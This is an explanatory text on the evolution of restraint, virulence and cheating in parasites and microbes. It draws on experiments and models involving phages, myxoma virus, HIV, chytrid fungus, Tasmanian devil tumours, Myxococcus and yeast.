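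Under local migration, most phages evolved to be what the researchers called prudent, but rapacious phages evolved when migrants could go anywhere. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when the two shared a culture, although prudent phages produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. The same conflict exists between milkers and killers. The phages evolved these strategies during the experiment, whereas Revynthi and colleagues had to breed their early- and late-leaving mites by artificial selection.

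Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, found that mutations in a single gene, *rI*, make the phage T4 more virulent and were enough to explain why better competitors were less productive. Rapacious phages enter and leave their hosts quickly, so they soon run out of bacteria. Rapacious mutants were more common when migration was unrestricted. If one mutation is enough to make a phage rapacious, such mutants must keep appearing under local migration too, and the population stays prudent only because they fail to spread.

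Michael Boots and Michael Mealor varied how far hosts could move. According to Yong (2008), in *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations*, they raised larvae of the moth *Plodia interpunctella* with a virus that infects them. The larvae eat their way through the food they live in, so they could travel widely in soft food but kept meeting the same few neighbours in hard food. After 40 weeks, or eight generations, the virus from the hard food was about three times less infective than the virus from the soft food.

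The explanation is again self-shading. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes how aggressive parasites in a poorly connected population infect every nearby host and are left with no new ones to infect. A whole cluster of these parasites may then die out before any reach a new cluster of hosts. Milder parasites more often have uninfected hosts within reach.

The moth virus evolved to be less infectious, which is different from being less harmful to the larvae it infects. A virus could evolve either trait without the other. Lower infectivity is still a form of restraint, because the resource these viruses share is the local supply of uninfected larvae.

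In a third experiment, low infectivity may simply have benefited the phages that had it. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes a phage that evolved on plates for about 550 generations. A single change in its outer shell protein made it slower to attach to bacteria. It formed larger plaques, the clear areas where phages have killed the bacteria, with more phages per unit of area. The time it took to burst a cell and the number of phages released did not change.

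The researchers' model suggests that less sticky phages drift further before they attach, and so reach more bacteria. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020), in *Social Bacteriophages*, attribute the same result to the extra time bacteria have to multiply before infection. If the first explanation is right, a less sticky phage gives up nothing, because it reaches more hosts itself. If the second is right, it also helps any rival that gets to the bacteria first, and it benefits only if most of the phages nearby are its relatives.

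### Restraint among three strains

In the three-strain experiment that Nahum, Harding and Kerr published in 2011, the resistant *E. coli* evolved restraint only when it lived with both other strains and migration was limited to neighbouring wells. The researchers ran five populations under each of three conditions. Each three-strain community occupied 192 wells, while the resistant strain on its own occupied 96, to keep its total numbers similar. Every 12 hours a robot diluted the cultures 40-fold into fresh food, and each well then had a one-in-three chance of receiving cells from another well. After 36 rounds, or 18 days, the researchers took eight resistant bacteria from each population and tested them against their common ancestor.

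The chance of receiving migrants was the same whether they came from nearby or from anywhere, so their origin explained the difference in restraint.

Beneficial mutations spread slowly when cells can move only short distances, so the resistant strain might instead have had less success in spreading its improvements. Researchers at the BEACON Center, a US centre for the study of evolution, ran other experiments with *E. coli* in grids of 96 subpopulations and found that populations with less migration adapted more slowly at first. But in the three-strain experiment, the resistant bacteria that lived alone also moved only between neighbouring wells, and they became the strongest competitors of all.

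The other two strains might still have acted as barriers, breaking up the resistant strain into isolated patches. Nahum and colleagues tested this with computer simulations. Alongside each full community, they ran a second population that contained only resistant cells and forced it to occupy the same wells as the resistant cells in the first. Its patches were equally isolated, but its mutants had no influence on which patches survived. After 100 rounds, the second population had evolved slower growth than cells whose patches the researchers kept shuffling, though not as slow as in the full community. After 400 rounds, isolation alone no longer made a difference, but growth in the full community was still slower.

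Isolation can therefore delay the spread of faster growth but cannot stop it on its own. In the simulations, the sensitive strain stopped it by overrunning patches where fast growers had displaced the toxin producers. When the researchers shuffled the patches, the fast growers avoided being overrun, and restraint did not last.

The laboratory experiment was too short to show the whole process. In the simulations, communities with unrestricted migration tended to lose strains in the long run, whereas all three strains survived the 18 days in the laboratory. The resistant strain also had little time to evolve faster growth, so the experiment can't show how long restraint would last.

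### What the experiments have in common

In all these experiments, individuals competed mostly with their neighbours, and few of their offspring travelled far. Greedy variants therefore suffered the shortages they caused, and restrained ones kept much of what they saved. Restrained variants also needed places where their extra descendants could spread. The phages could spread into cultures that greedier phages had emptied of bacteria and that bacteria had then recolonised, and the resistant *E. coli* could spread into wells occupied by a strain it could displace. The moth virus had no separate patches, but it needed uninfected larvae nearby.

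Population structure favours restraint only when there is some migration, but not too much. If no phages move, nothing recolonises a culture after its phages have died out. If too many move, all the cultures rise and crash together, and none is left to restock the others. A variant that overexploits its patch can also escape more easily when migrants travel far. Models of host movement give similar results. In *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations*, pathogens evolved to be more virulent when migration became less harmful to infected animals.

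In another experiment, staying close together favoured cooperators only when the benefit came back to them. Nahum and colleagues describe Harcombe's work on *Salmonella* that lived on acetate, a waste product of an *E. coli* strain. The *E. coli* needed the amino acid methionine, which it could get only from the *Salmonella*. Releasing methionine was a burden to the *Salmonella*, but on lactose plates a mutant that did so displaced the ordinary type, because the well-fed *E. coli* beside it gave it more acetate. The mutant lost in a flask, where all the *Salmonella* shared the acetate, and on plates that already contained acetate, where it got nothing extra for its methionine.

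Population structure can also fail to favour restraint when too many parasites compete for too few hosts. Domingo-Calap and colleagues report that when bacteria were scarce, rapacious variants of the phage φ2 outcompeted prudent ones whether or not the population was structured. Structure favoured prudent variants only when bacteria were plentiful.

*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* examines this kind of crowding in the same phage. The researchers set up 24 populations of 12 wells each and followed them for three transfers, or about 20 phage generations. They started each well with about 100 bacteria and 100 million phages, so that many phages entered the same cell. Some variants killed faster in shared cells but spread less well to new cells. When rivals share a cell, they immediately use whatever a slow killer leaves, so living in a small patch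 gives it little protection. The experiment began with a mixture of strains that had evolved earlier under different conditions, so it shows which existing strategies do well but doesn't measure how often new ones arise.

### Ants that attack migrants

Residents that kill newcomers can also limit migration. In the queenless ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, small ants do the colony's work and also reproduce, while larger ants only reproduce. These cheaters leave more offspring than workers do, but a colony with too few workers collapses.

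Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2026), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, modelled two such colonies. Among workers, workers grow at a rate of 1 and cheaters at 1.5. Among cheaters, workers grow at a rate of −0.01, because their work takes effort but achieves nothing, and cheaters at 0. Crowding limits an all-worker colony to about 10,000 ants. In an isolated colony, cheaters always grow faster than workers, so they take over and the colony dies out.

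Suppose now that ants move between the colonies and that residents kill a fraction *h* of the arrivals. If the colonies are alike, each receives as many migrants as it sends, except for those that residents kill. Migration therefore lowers each type's growth rate by *h* times its migration rate. Cheaters migrate more than workers, so they pay an extra penalty of

*h* × (cheater migration rate − worker migration rate)

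In a colony with hardly any workers left, a worker grows only 0.01 more slowly than a cheater. If the penalty is greater than 0.01, the workers' share rises again and the colony can recover. In a colony made up almost entirely of workers, a cheater's advantage is 0.5, so a penalty greater than 0.5 keeps cheaters out. If the penalty is between 0.01 and 0.5, the two types can coexist, which is a component tragedy rather than a collapse.

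Residents' hostility to newcomers helps only because cheaters migrate more. When both types migrate at the same rate, hostility puts cheaters at no relative disadvantage, and the colonies always die out, however many newcomers the residents kill. Without hostility, colonies can survive if they differ from each other and cheaters leave at a rate far above the one biologists have measured.

The measured migration rates are roughly 0.01 per generation for cheaters and 0.00001 for workers. Even if residents killed every migrant, the penalty would be 0.00999, just below the 0.01 at which two similar colonies are certain to escape extinction. Hostile colonies can still survive at such rates if they start with different mixtures of workers and cheaters. The rates are known only to the nearest power of ten, and Das Bairagya and Chakraborty inferred the cost of 0.01 from what is known of the ants,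 so the model can't show whether real colonies reach the threshold for certain survival.

These ants attack intruders from neighbouring colonies more fiercely than intruders from far away. To see whether this helps, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty modelled five colonies in a ring, with a 10% chance that a migrant came from a distant colony. Colonies could survive with less cheater migration if residents killed 75% of neighbours and 50% of strangers than if they did the reverse. But most migrants were neighbours, so the first policy killed 72.5% of all arrivals and the second only 52.5%. The result therefore supports greater hostility overall. Showing that the ants gain by telling neighbours from strangers would require comparing policies with the same overall death rate.

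## What decides how much harm a parasite does to its host?

Selection favours the level of virulence that lets an infection spread to the most new hosts before it ends. A parasite that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread, but the growth that harms the host often also helps the parasite infect others, so parasites seldom evolve to be harmless. Competition between strains inside one host can raise virulence further. A parasite can drive its host species extinct if it keeps spreading after hosts become rare.

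### Why parasites don't simply become harmless

According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, the conventional wisdom until the 1980s was that parasites evolve to become harmless. A parasite that kills its host loses the place it lives, so biologists expected parasites that had long infected a host species to do it little harm, and they took a deadly disease as a sign that the parasite was new to its host.

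Myxoma virus causes a small skin tumour in its natural host, the South American forest rabbit, and the tumour disappears after some weeks. In the European rabbit, which was first exposed to the virus only recently, it causes myxomatosis, a disease that at first killed nearly every animal it infected. This difference seemed to be a perfect example of a parasite becoming milder as it evolves with its host. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts that textbooks presented the mild infection as the end point of that evolution.

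Robert May and Roy Anderson objected in 1983 that this outcome follows only if a parasite's virulence has no effect on how easily it spreads or how long an infection lasts. For most parasites, virulence affects at least one of these. A parasite has to multiply to reach a new host, and multiplying does damage. A mutant that grew too slowly to cause any harm might also fail to infect new hosts, or the host's immune system might clear it within days.

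The mildness of parasites that have long lived with their hosts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kerr and colleagues point out that many parasites that jump to a new species must die out, some because they are too virulent. Biologists never see most of these failures.

### The trade-off model

Suppose that an infected host infects others at rate *B*. The parasite adds *A* to the host's death rate, and *M* is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, through recovery or natural death. An infection then lasts 1/(*M* + *A*) on average, so each case causes

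*B*/(*M* + *A*)

new infections. If *B* were the same whatever the value of *A*, the best *A* would be zero, which is the old belief. If *B* rose in proportion to *A*, more harm would always mean more new infections, and virulence would rise as far as it could. An intermediate level is best only if transmission rises with virulence but by less and less.

One curve with this shape is the square root. Take *M* = 1 per month, so that a harmless infection lasts a month on average, and *B* = 4√*A*:

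| Added death rate *A* | Transmission rate *B* | Average length of infection (months) | New infections per case | Infections that end because the parasite kills the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 9 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 90% |

The best *A* is 1, the same as *M*. Raising *A* by 1% raises *B* by about 0.5%, because of the square root. It also raises the rate at which infections end, *M* + *A*, by 1% multiplied by *A*'s share of the total. The gain and loss balance when that share is one half, so *A* = *M*. Half of infections then end because the parasite kills its host. The disease is very dangerous, but selection in this model would remove any milder strain.

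*Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens* (Ghodsi and Wild, 2025) uses a more general curve, in which a 1% rise in *A* raises *B* by *n*%. By the same reasoning, the best strain kills a fraction *n* of its hosts, which is a quarter of them if *n* = 0.25 and nine in ten if *n* = 0.9. The model can therefore predict almost any death rate, depending on the curve, which biologists have measured for very few diseases.

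Its predictions about change are more useful. If *M* doubles because hosts die sooner of other causes, the best *A* doubles too, since a parasite loses less by killing a host that would soon have died anyway.

### Myxoma virus in Australia

In 1950, Australian researchers infected wild European rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley to test it as a rabbit control. The virus seemed to die out, but in December it reappeared and spread rapidly across the south-east of the continent, where floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country. Mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts from one rabbit's skin to the next. The strain killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits, typically in 10 to 12 days.

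Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus became dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing the original strain, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. These milder strains still killed 90 to 99% of the rabbits they infected.

The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by injecting virus from the field into small groups of laboratory rabbits. These belong to the same species as the wild ones but had not evolved alongside the virus, so they served as a fixed yardstick. The researchers sorted the viruses into five grades:

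| Grade | Laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | up to 13 |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–28 |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 |
| 5 | under 50% | – |

Grade 1 soon became rare. For the next 30 years, most viruses from the field were grade 3, and a smaller number were grade 4.

Experiments with mosquitoes showed why the most and least lethal strains did badly. A mosquito picks up enough virus to pass on only where the rabbit's skin contains a great deal of it. Grade 1 virus, the most lethal, reached that level quickly but soon killed the rabbit. Grade 5 virus, the least lethal, spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled it. Grade 4 virus stayed above that level longest and spread best.

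This trade-off differs slightly from the one in the formula. The mildest strain did badly because its infections ended in recovery, so *M* fell as *A* rose. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that biologists originally described the myxoma trade-off as one between virulence and recovery. There is therefore no reason to expect the virus to kill exactly half of its hosts.

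Grade 4 spread best, but grade 3 dominated in the field, most likely because the rabbits were evolving resistance. Each year at Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with the same grade 3 strain. The share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven annual epidemics. A grade 3 virus behaves like a milder one in resistant rabbits, so the virus that spreads best among them looks more virulent when tested in laboratory rabbits, which lack that resistance.

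The virus also spread through Europe after a French landowner released another strain in 1952. Rabbits in Britain evolved resistance more slowly, but by 1976 nearly 80% of those from one site survived a grade 3 virus. By 1981 about 36% of British viruses were grade 2, and grade 4 had almost disappeared.

### The return of lethal myxoma

Some Australian viruses from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the 1950 strain had, yet they killed at most about half of the wild rabbits of that decade. When researchers gave the 1950 strain to wild rabbits in the 1990s, most recovered without trouble. The virus had become deadlier to rabbits without resistance, but the disease was much less deadly in the wild than it had been in 1950.

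Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015 on laboratory rabbits. Most of the rabbits collapsed suddenly, often with bacteria throughout their organs and no sign of inflammation around them. The 1950 virus had killed differently. Antibacterial drugs did not help rabbits infected with the 1950 virus, but they extended average survival with one 1993 virus from about 12 days to 16. Kerr and colleagues therefore warn against comparing modern virulence grades directly with the old ones.

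Inflammation may produce scabs that keep insects away from the myxoma virus in a rabbit's skin. If so, selection in resistant wild rabbits would favour viruses that suppress inflammation. In a rabbit without resistance, the same ability can disable the immune system so thoroughly that bacteria overrun the body. The sudden deaths in the laboratory would then be a side effect of a trait that helps the virus spread among resistant rabbits. Nobody has found the mutations responsible, so this remains a hypothesis. But viruses in Britain evolved to cause a similar disease through almost entirely different mutations, which is hard to explain by chance.

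### HIV in Uganda

HIV allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure both transmission and the length of infection in people. Without treatment, the amount of virus in the blood settles for years at a fairly steady level called the set-point viral load. This level varies more than ten-thousandfold between people, and the virus's genes account for perhaps 20 to 40% of that variation, so selection can act on it.

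Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues (2016), in *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, studied 817 couples in which only one partner had HIV at first. People with the lowest viral loads infected their partners at a rate of 0.019 per year, and those with the highest at 0.14. In a related group of 562 people, the expected time to AIDS fell from 40 years at the lowest loads to 5 at the highest.

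Multiplying infectiousness by the length of infection gives a rough measure of total transmission, which is 0.019 × 40 = 0.76 at the low end and 0.14 × 5 = 0.70 at the high end. Total transmission therefore barely changes despite a sevenfold difference in infectiousness. Blanquart and colleagues estimated that the virus would spread best at an average load of about 2,500 copies per millilitre, with a margin of error from about 400 to 10,000.

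People infected in the late 1990s averaged about 30,000 copies, well above the optimum, so the model predicted that the virus would become milder. The average fell to about 9,000 among people infected after 2005. Treatment probably contributed little to this drop, because it reached the area only in 2004 and doctors gave it only to people whose immune systems had already deteriorated. However, only 81 people in the comparison had caught the virus after 2005.

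In North America and Europe, by contrast, two estimates imply that average viral loads rose between two- and fourfold over 28 years. The theory could explain both trends if the virus started above its optimum where loads fell and below it where they rose. But because the theory can fit either a rise or a fall, neither counts as support without an independent estimate of the optimum. The Ugandan study is valuable because it supplied one.

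HIV doesn't become more virulent within each patient, which is puzzling. The virus mutates fast, and variants that copy themselves faster should take over long before the patient infects anyone else, even if they shorten the infection. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* (Longley, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that viral load depends on many mutations that each slow the virus very slightly. Selection removes such mutations so slowly that viral load changes little over the years of an infection. Simulations produced realistic values for viral load and its heritability, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

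### A more virulent HIV variant

In *A highly virulent variant of HIV-1 circulating in the Netherlands*, Wymant, Bezemer and colleagues (2022) reported 109 people with an unusually harmful strain. Their viral loads were about 3.5 to 5.5 times higher than other patients', and they lost CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, twice as fast. Without treatment, a man in his thirties with this variant would reach advanced infection about 9 months after diagnosis, compared with 36 months for other strains. The patients were typical of people with HIV in the Netherlands in age, sex and place of birth, so the virus itself probably caused the greater harm.

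The variant also seems to spread more easily. It formed the tenth-largest of 1,783 clusters of related infections in the Dutch data. This fits poorly with the trade-off theory, under which such a strain should lose more from its patients' rapid decline than it gains in infectiousness.

Treatment probably doesn't explain the variant's virulence, because most of the variant's evolution took place before 1992, when effective combination therapy did not yet exist. Treatment can favour more virulence because it ends the infectious period whatever the strain, which amounts to a higher *M*. But Wymant and colleagues conclude that, on balance, treatment helps to prevent virulent variants, because it reduces the total spread of every strain and so leaves fewer opportunities for new mutations.

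The variant's later history fits the theory better. Diagnoses were stable until about 2013 and have since declined, though the numbers are small. *Evidence for circulation of high-virulence HIV-1 subtype B variants* (Franceschi, Drake and colleagues, 2025) reports three more unusually harmful variants in the United Kingdom. People with them reached the same advanced stage in about two years, compared with three and a half for the reference group. These variants and their closest relatives have circulated for decades without growing unusually fast. Harmful variants evidently arise quite often and don't take over, although treatment and prevention may have held them back as much as any trade-off.

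### How strong is the evidence?

Biologists have good evidence that growing faster often makes a parasite both more harmful and more infectious. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists examples from malaria in mice and people, a bacterium that infects water fleas, and a parasite of monarch butterflies. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that bacterial strains that caused worse eye swelling also spread faster to uninfected animals.

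There is much less evidence that transmission levels off as virulence rises, which the model requires to predict an intermediate optimum. In 2017, *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* identified only a few studies that had tested the shape of the curve. HIV is still one of the few parasites for which researchers have measured the whole trade-off.

The model may also leave out the limit that host recovery places on many parasites. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* argues that the early focus on death obscured the importance of recovery. Most infections rarely kill, so a cold virus that grew faster would probably lose more transmission to a quicker immune response than to host deaths.

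*The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that wait in soil or water for their next host and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. The trade-off is well supported as an explanation of why parasites stay harmful, but biologists can't use it to predict how harmful a new disease will become unless they have measured how that disease's transmission changes with its virulence.

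### Several strains in one host

So far, we have assumed that each host carries only one strain. When several strains infect the same host, it becomes a shared resource. A strain that grows faster infects more new hosts, but it also kills the shared host sooner, which harms every strain inside.

The square-root model can show how much this matters. Let each strain's transmission depend on its own virulence, and let the host's added death rate be the average over the strains it carries. If *r* is the relatedness among the parasites in a host, raising a strain's virulence by one unit raises that average by *r*. Selection balances when

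1/(2*A*) = *r*/(*M* + *A*), so *A* = *M*/(2*r* − 1)

With a single strain, *r* is 1 and *A* equals *M*, as before. At *r* = 0.75, *A* is twice *M*, and two-thirds of infections end in the host's death. With two unrelated strains in every host, *r* is 0.5, and selection favours more harm however harmful the parasite already is.

Beyond *A* = *M*, each rise in virulence lowers the number of new infections per case, so the parasites become scarcer as they become more harmful. This could drive the parasite extinct, but in practice the growing scarcity should usually prevent that. As infections become rarer, fewer hosts catch two strains at once, so *r* rises and selection for greater harm weakens.

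Alharbi, Sandhu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management*, modelled hosts that carry several species of parasite, to test whether farmers would benefit from releasing more than one against a pest. Each added species caused all the parasites to evolve greater virulence. But the extra species sometimes did little to reduce the pest population, and too many could be counterproductive, because hosts that died quickly passed on fewer infections. In some cases, evolution drove one or more of the parasite species extinct.

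The result reverses when strains compete by attacking one another instead of by growing faster. Many bacteria make toxins that kill rival strains. Making a toxin leaves a cell less energy for growth, and the toxin reduces the number of bacteria in the host, so the host suffers less. Massey, Buckling and ffrench-Constant reported in 2004 that insect-killing bacteria did less harm to caterpillars in mixed infections when the strains could kill each other.

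This effect should be strongest at intermediate relatedness. If all the bacteria in a host are identical, they have no rivals to poison. If there are very many strains, killing one rival mostly makes room for the others.

Mixed infections can also be milder when the harm comes from a public good, such as the molecule that weakens the host's defences in Frank's model. In that model, ten unrelated strains produce only a tenth as much as a single strain. Mixing therefore makes parasites less harmful if they have to cooperate to exploit their host, although it makes fast-growing parasites more dangerous. Predicting the effect of a second strain requires knowing how the parasite causes harm.

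### When a parasite can eliminate its host

A parasite that depends on one host species usually has too few hosts left to keep spreading before it can wipe out the species. In the simplest models, the transmission rate is proportional to the density of uninfected hosts. If each case causes two new infections at full density, it causes one at half density, and below that the epidemic shrinks. Myxoma virus killed 99 to 100% of the rabbits in some places and about 99% of those in Britain, but rabbits survived in both Australia and Europe.

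A parasite may still drive its host extinct without killing every animal, because a strong Allee effect or bad luck can eliminate the few that remain. Under a strong Allee effect, a population that falls below a threshold size tends to keep shrinking until it dies out. Alharbi and colleagues note that a specialist parasite can hardly eradicate a pest without such an effect. Extinction of this kind resembles evolutionary suicide through a threshold, except that a newly arrived parasite may push its host below the threshold without evolving.

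Rarity may not protect a host from a parasite that also infects other species. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* grows in the skin of amphibians and spreads through water by swimming spores. It infects hundreds of species, some of which carry it with little harm. In the mountains of south-eastern Australia, the common eastern froglet sustains the fungus in ponds where endangered corroboree frogs die of it. Because most transmission comes from the froglet, the loss of corroboree frogs barely affects the fungus's spread. Selection therefore does little to make the fungus less deadly to them.

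Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the fungal disease chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct. Lambert and colleagues replied that the data and methods were too weak to support the figure of 501. The exact number is uncertain, but few biologists doubt that the fungus has caused extinctions.

Myxoma virus had no such reservoir in Australia or Europe, so once the rabbits in an area were dead, no other species kept the most lethal strain in circulation.

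Evolution can also save a host population from disease. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated populations struck by a new disease, some with an outside reservoir of infection and some without. They distinguish genes that prevent infection from genes that help an infected animal survive. Infected animals with the second kind stay alive but keep spreading the disease, which may endanger more vulnerable species nearby. Evolution doesn't always save the population, and Balstad and Baskett cite local extinctions from disease in bighorn sheep, Spanish ibex and black-footed ferrets.

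### The Tasmanian devil's tumour

Tasmanian devils suffer from a cancer that behaves as a parasite. Its living cells pass between devils through bites, and all tumours of the main type descend from the cells of a single animal. Biologists first saw the disease in 1996. It usually kills within about a year, and some local populations have fallen by up to 90%.

Low numbers protect devils less than they protect rabbits, because devils bite one another often during the mating season. The tumour can therefore keep spreading as the population shrinks, much like the sexually transmitted diseases in Boldin and Kisdi's models. Early models of the epidemic predicted that whole populations would disappear.

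Tasmanian devils have mostly persisted at low numbers despite a contagious facial tumour. Balstad and Baskett count them among the species that have evolved some defence, in this case immunity to the tumour.

From tumour genomes, Patton and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each infected devil had passed the cancer to about 3.5 others at the epidemic's peak but to only about one by the time of the study. At that rate the disease would persist without growing. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison re-examined the work in 2024 and concluded that many of the mutations it relied on were errors, which made the estimate unreliable. Devils have survived in places where the disease has been present for decades, which is better evidence that they can live with it, but this doesn't show whether they survive because the tumour has changed, because the devils have changed or because they now live at lower density.

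## What happens when microbes cheat?

Cheating microbes can drive a population extinct, but they often coexist with the cooperators they exploit. Researchers can start the same population of bacteria or yeast many times, with or without cheaters, and follow it for dozens of generations in a few days, whereas they can't rerun the Tasmanian devils' epidemic to find out why the devils survived.

### Cheaters that can't make spores alone

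*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts in groups. Its cells secrete enzymes and antibiotics that kill other bacteria and digest them outside the cell. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. According to Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024) in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, only a small minority of these cells turn into round spores that can survive starvation, while the rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. When food returns, the spores germinate and the cycle starts again.

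*Myxococcus* cells have to exchange several chemical signals to build a fruiting body. A mutant that makes too little of one signal forms few or no spores on its own. When mixed with normal cells, it can respond to their signals and turn a larger share of its cells into spores than they do. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* describes a cheater that made up 1% of a mixture of starving cells but about 25% of the spores.

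That is a 33-fold advantage per cell. If this advantage held at every frequency and growth between famines didn't change the proportions, cheaters would make up 92% of the population after a second famine and 99.7% after a third. So few signalling cells would then remain that hardly any spores could form.

In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported an experiment on cheating over repeated famines. According to *MyxoEE-2*, their laboratory's account of the experiment, they mixed each of three cheaters with cooperators at a ratio of 1 to 99. They then put the mixtures through five cycles, each a period of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. The outcome depended on the cheater. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency with little effect on total numbers, and others did so after a severe crash. In some mixtures the crash eliminated the cheaters but spared the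 cooperators, and in others the whole population died.

Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reported that most of the mixed populations died out. But *MyxoEE-2* lists coexistence among the main results, so extinction was only one of several outcomes.

A later experiment helps explain why cheaters don't keep their advantage. In *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) mixed normal cells with a mutant that lacks one signal. When normal cells made up at least half of the mixture, fruiting bodies formed, and the ratio of mutant to normal spores was about four times the starting ratio. With two mutants per normal cell, a few mounds formed but hardly any spores, and with four, no mounds formed. Cheaters therefore lose their advantage once they are too common, but by then few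 cells of either type may survive the famine.

### A proof that cheaters cause extinction

Schuster, Foxall and colleagues proved in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (2017) that under certain conditions even a tiny number of cheaters eventually destroys a population. A chemostat is a culture vessel with fresh medium continuously flowing in and an equal volume flowing out, so cells have to multiply fast enough to replace those that wash away. In the model, cells can't absorb the incoming food until an enzyme has digested it. Cooperators put a fraction *q* of the digested food they take up into growth and the rest into making the enzyme, while cheaters put all of theirs into growth.

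Let *X*₁ be the density of cooperators and *X*₂ that of cheaters. If *F* is the rate at which cheaters grow on the digested food, and *D* is the rate at which cells wash out, then

d*X*₁/d*t* = *X*₁(*qF* − *D*)

d*X*₂/d*t* = *X*₂(*F* − *D*)

The ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls at a rate of (1 − *q*)*F*, so it keeps falling as long as there is any digested food.

Suppose that *q* is 0.8 and *D* is 1. Cooperators can maintain their numbers only if *F* averages 1.25. At that level, cheaters would keep increasing at a rate of 0.25, which the limited food supply makes impossible. Cheaters can maintain their numbers if *F* averages 1, but then cooperators decline at a rate of 0.2, so no level of food can sustain both types. As the cooperators disappear, the enzyme washes out and the cheaters have nothing to eat.

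Under suitable conditions, cooperators without cheaters can persist if they start with enough enzyme or digested food. If they start with too little, they wash out before they build up a supply. This is a strong Allee effect, like the one that made extinction possible in the harvesting model.

The proof still holds if the inflow of food and the washout rate fluctuate within limits, or if digestion takes several chemical steps. But it assumes the vessel is perfectly mixed, so a cooperator gets no more of the digested food than a cheater. It also assumes that the two types absorb and use this food equally well, that they have no other food, and that cheating has no harmful side effects.

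A sequel, *Strong cooperation or tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (De Leenheer, Schuster and Smith, 2018), drops the assumption that cooperators and cheaters use food equally well. Cooperators can then exclude cheaters if they can sustain themselves at a lower concentration of digested food, as Tilman's rule predicts for competitors that share a single resource. Cooperators with a *q* of 0.8 would have to use scarce food so much better than cheaters that they make up for the fifth they put into the enzyme. Stable coexistence remains impossible except by exact coincidence.

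Schuster and colleagues found surprisingly few reports of cheaters destroying microbial populations, and none from a chemostat. They cite a chemostat experiment in which yeast that fermented glucose quickly and wastefully displaced yeast that used it slowly and efficiently. The wasteful type didn't depend on the efficient one, so it could survive without it.

### Why yeast cheaters coexist with producers

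Yeast that live on sucrose also depend on a shared enzyme, invertase, but cheaters don't usually destroy the population. According to *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013), yeast cells hold invertase between the cell membrane and the cell wall, and about 99% of the glucose and fructose it produces diffuses away to other cells, leaving 1% for the producer.

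Even this small private share can protect producers. When producers are common, glucose is plentiful and the extra 1% hardly speeds their growth. Cheaters then grow faster because they don't use resources to make invertase. When producers are scarce, glucose is too, and the extra 1% lets them grow faster than cheaters. The two types therefore tend towards a stable mixture.

Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers. Each day for five days, or about 50 generations, they diluted the cultures 667-fold into fresh medium. Cultures that began with enough cells moved towards a mixture in which only 8.6% of the cells were producers. Those that began with too few cells died out. Selection was increasing the share of producers in these cultures, but there were too few producers to supply the glucose that the population needed.

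The researchers then compared established mixtures with cultures that contained only producers, using six of each in every test:

| | Producers only | Producers and cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells that produce invertase | 100% | 8.6% |
| Cells per microlitre before the tests | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Cultures that survived a single 32,000-fold dilution | 6 | 0 |
| Cultures that survived a sudden, lasting rise in daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold | 6 | 1 |
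| Cultures that survived the same rise in two steps, ten days apart | 6 | 6 |

Before the tests, the difference in cell numbers between the mixed cultures and those without cheaters was within the margin of error. Monitoring only the size of the mixed population would therefore miss the loss of more than 90% of its producers. A 32,000-fold dilution left about 1.9 producers per microlitre in the cultures without cheaters but only 0.16 in the mixed ones, too few for the population to recover. Across a range of dilutions, the mixed cultures could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as the cultures without cheaters could. When conditions worsened in two steps, the mixed cultures had time to adjust to the first before the second.

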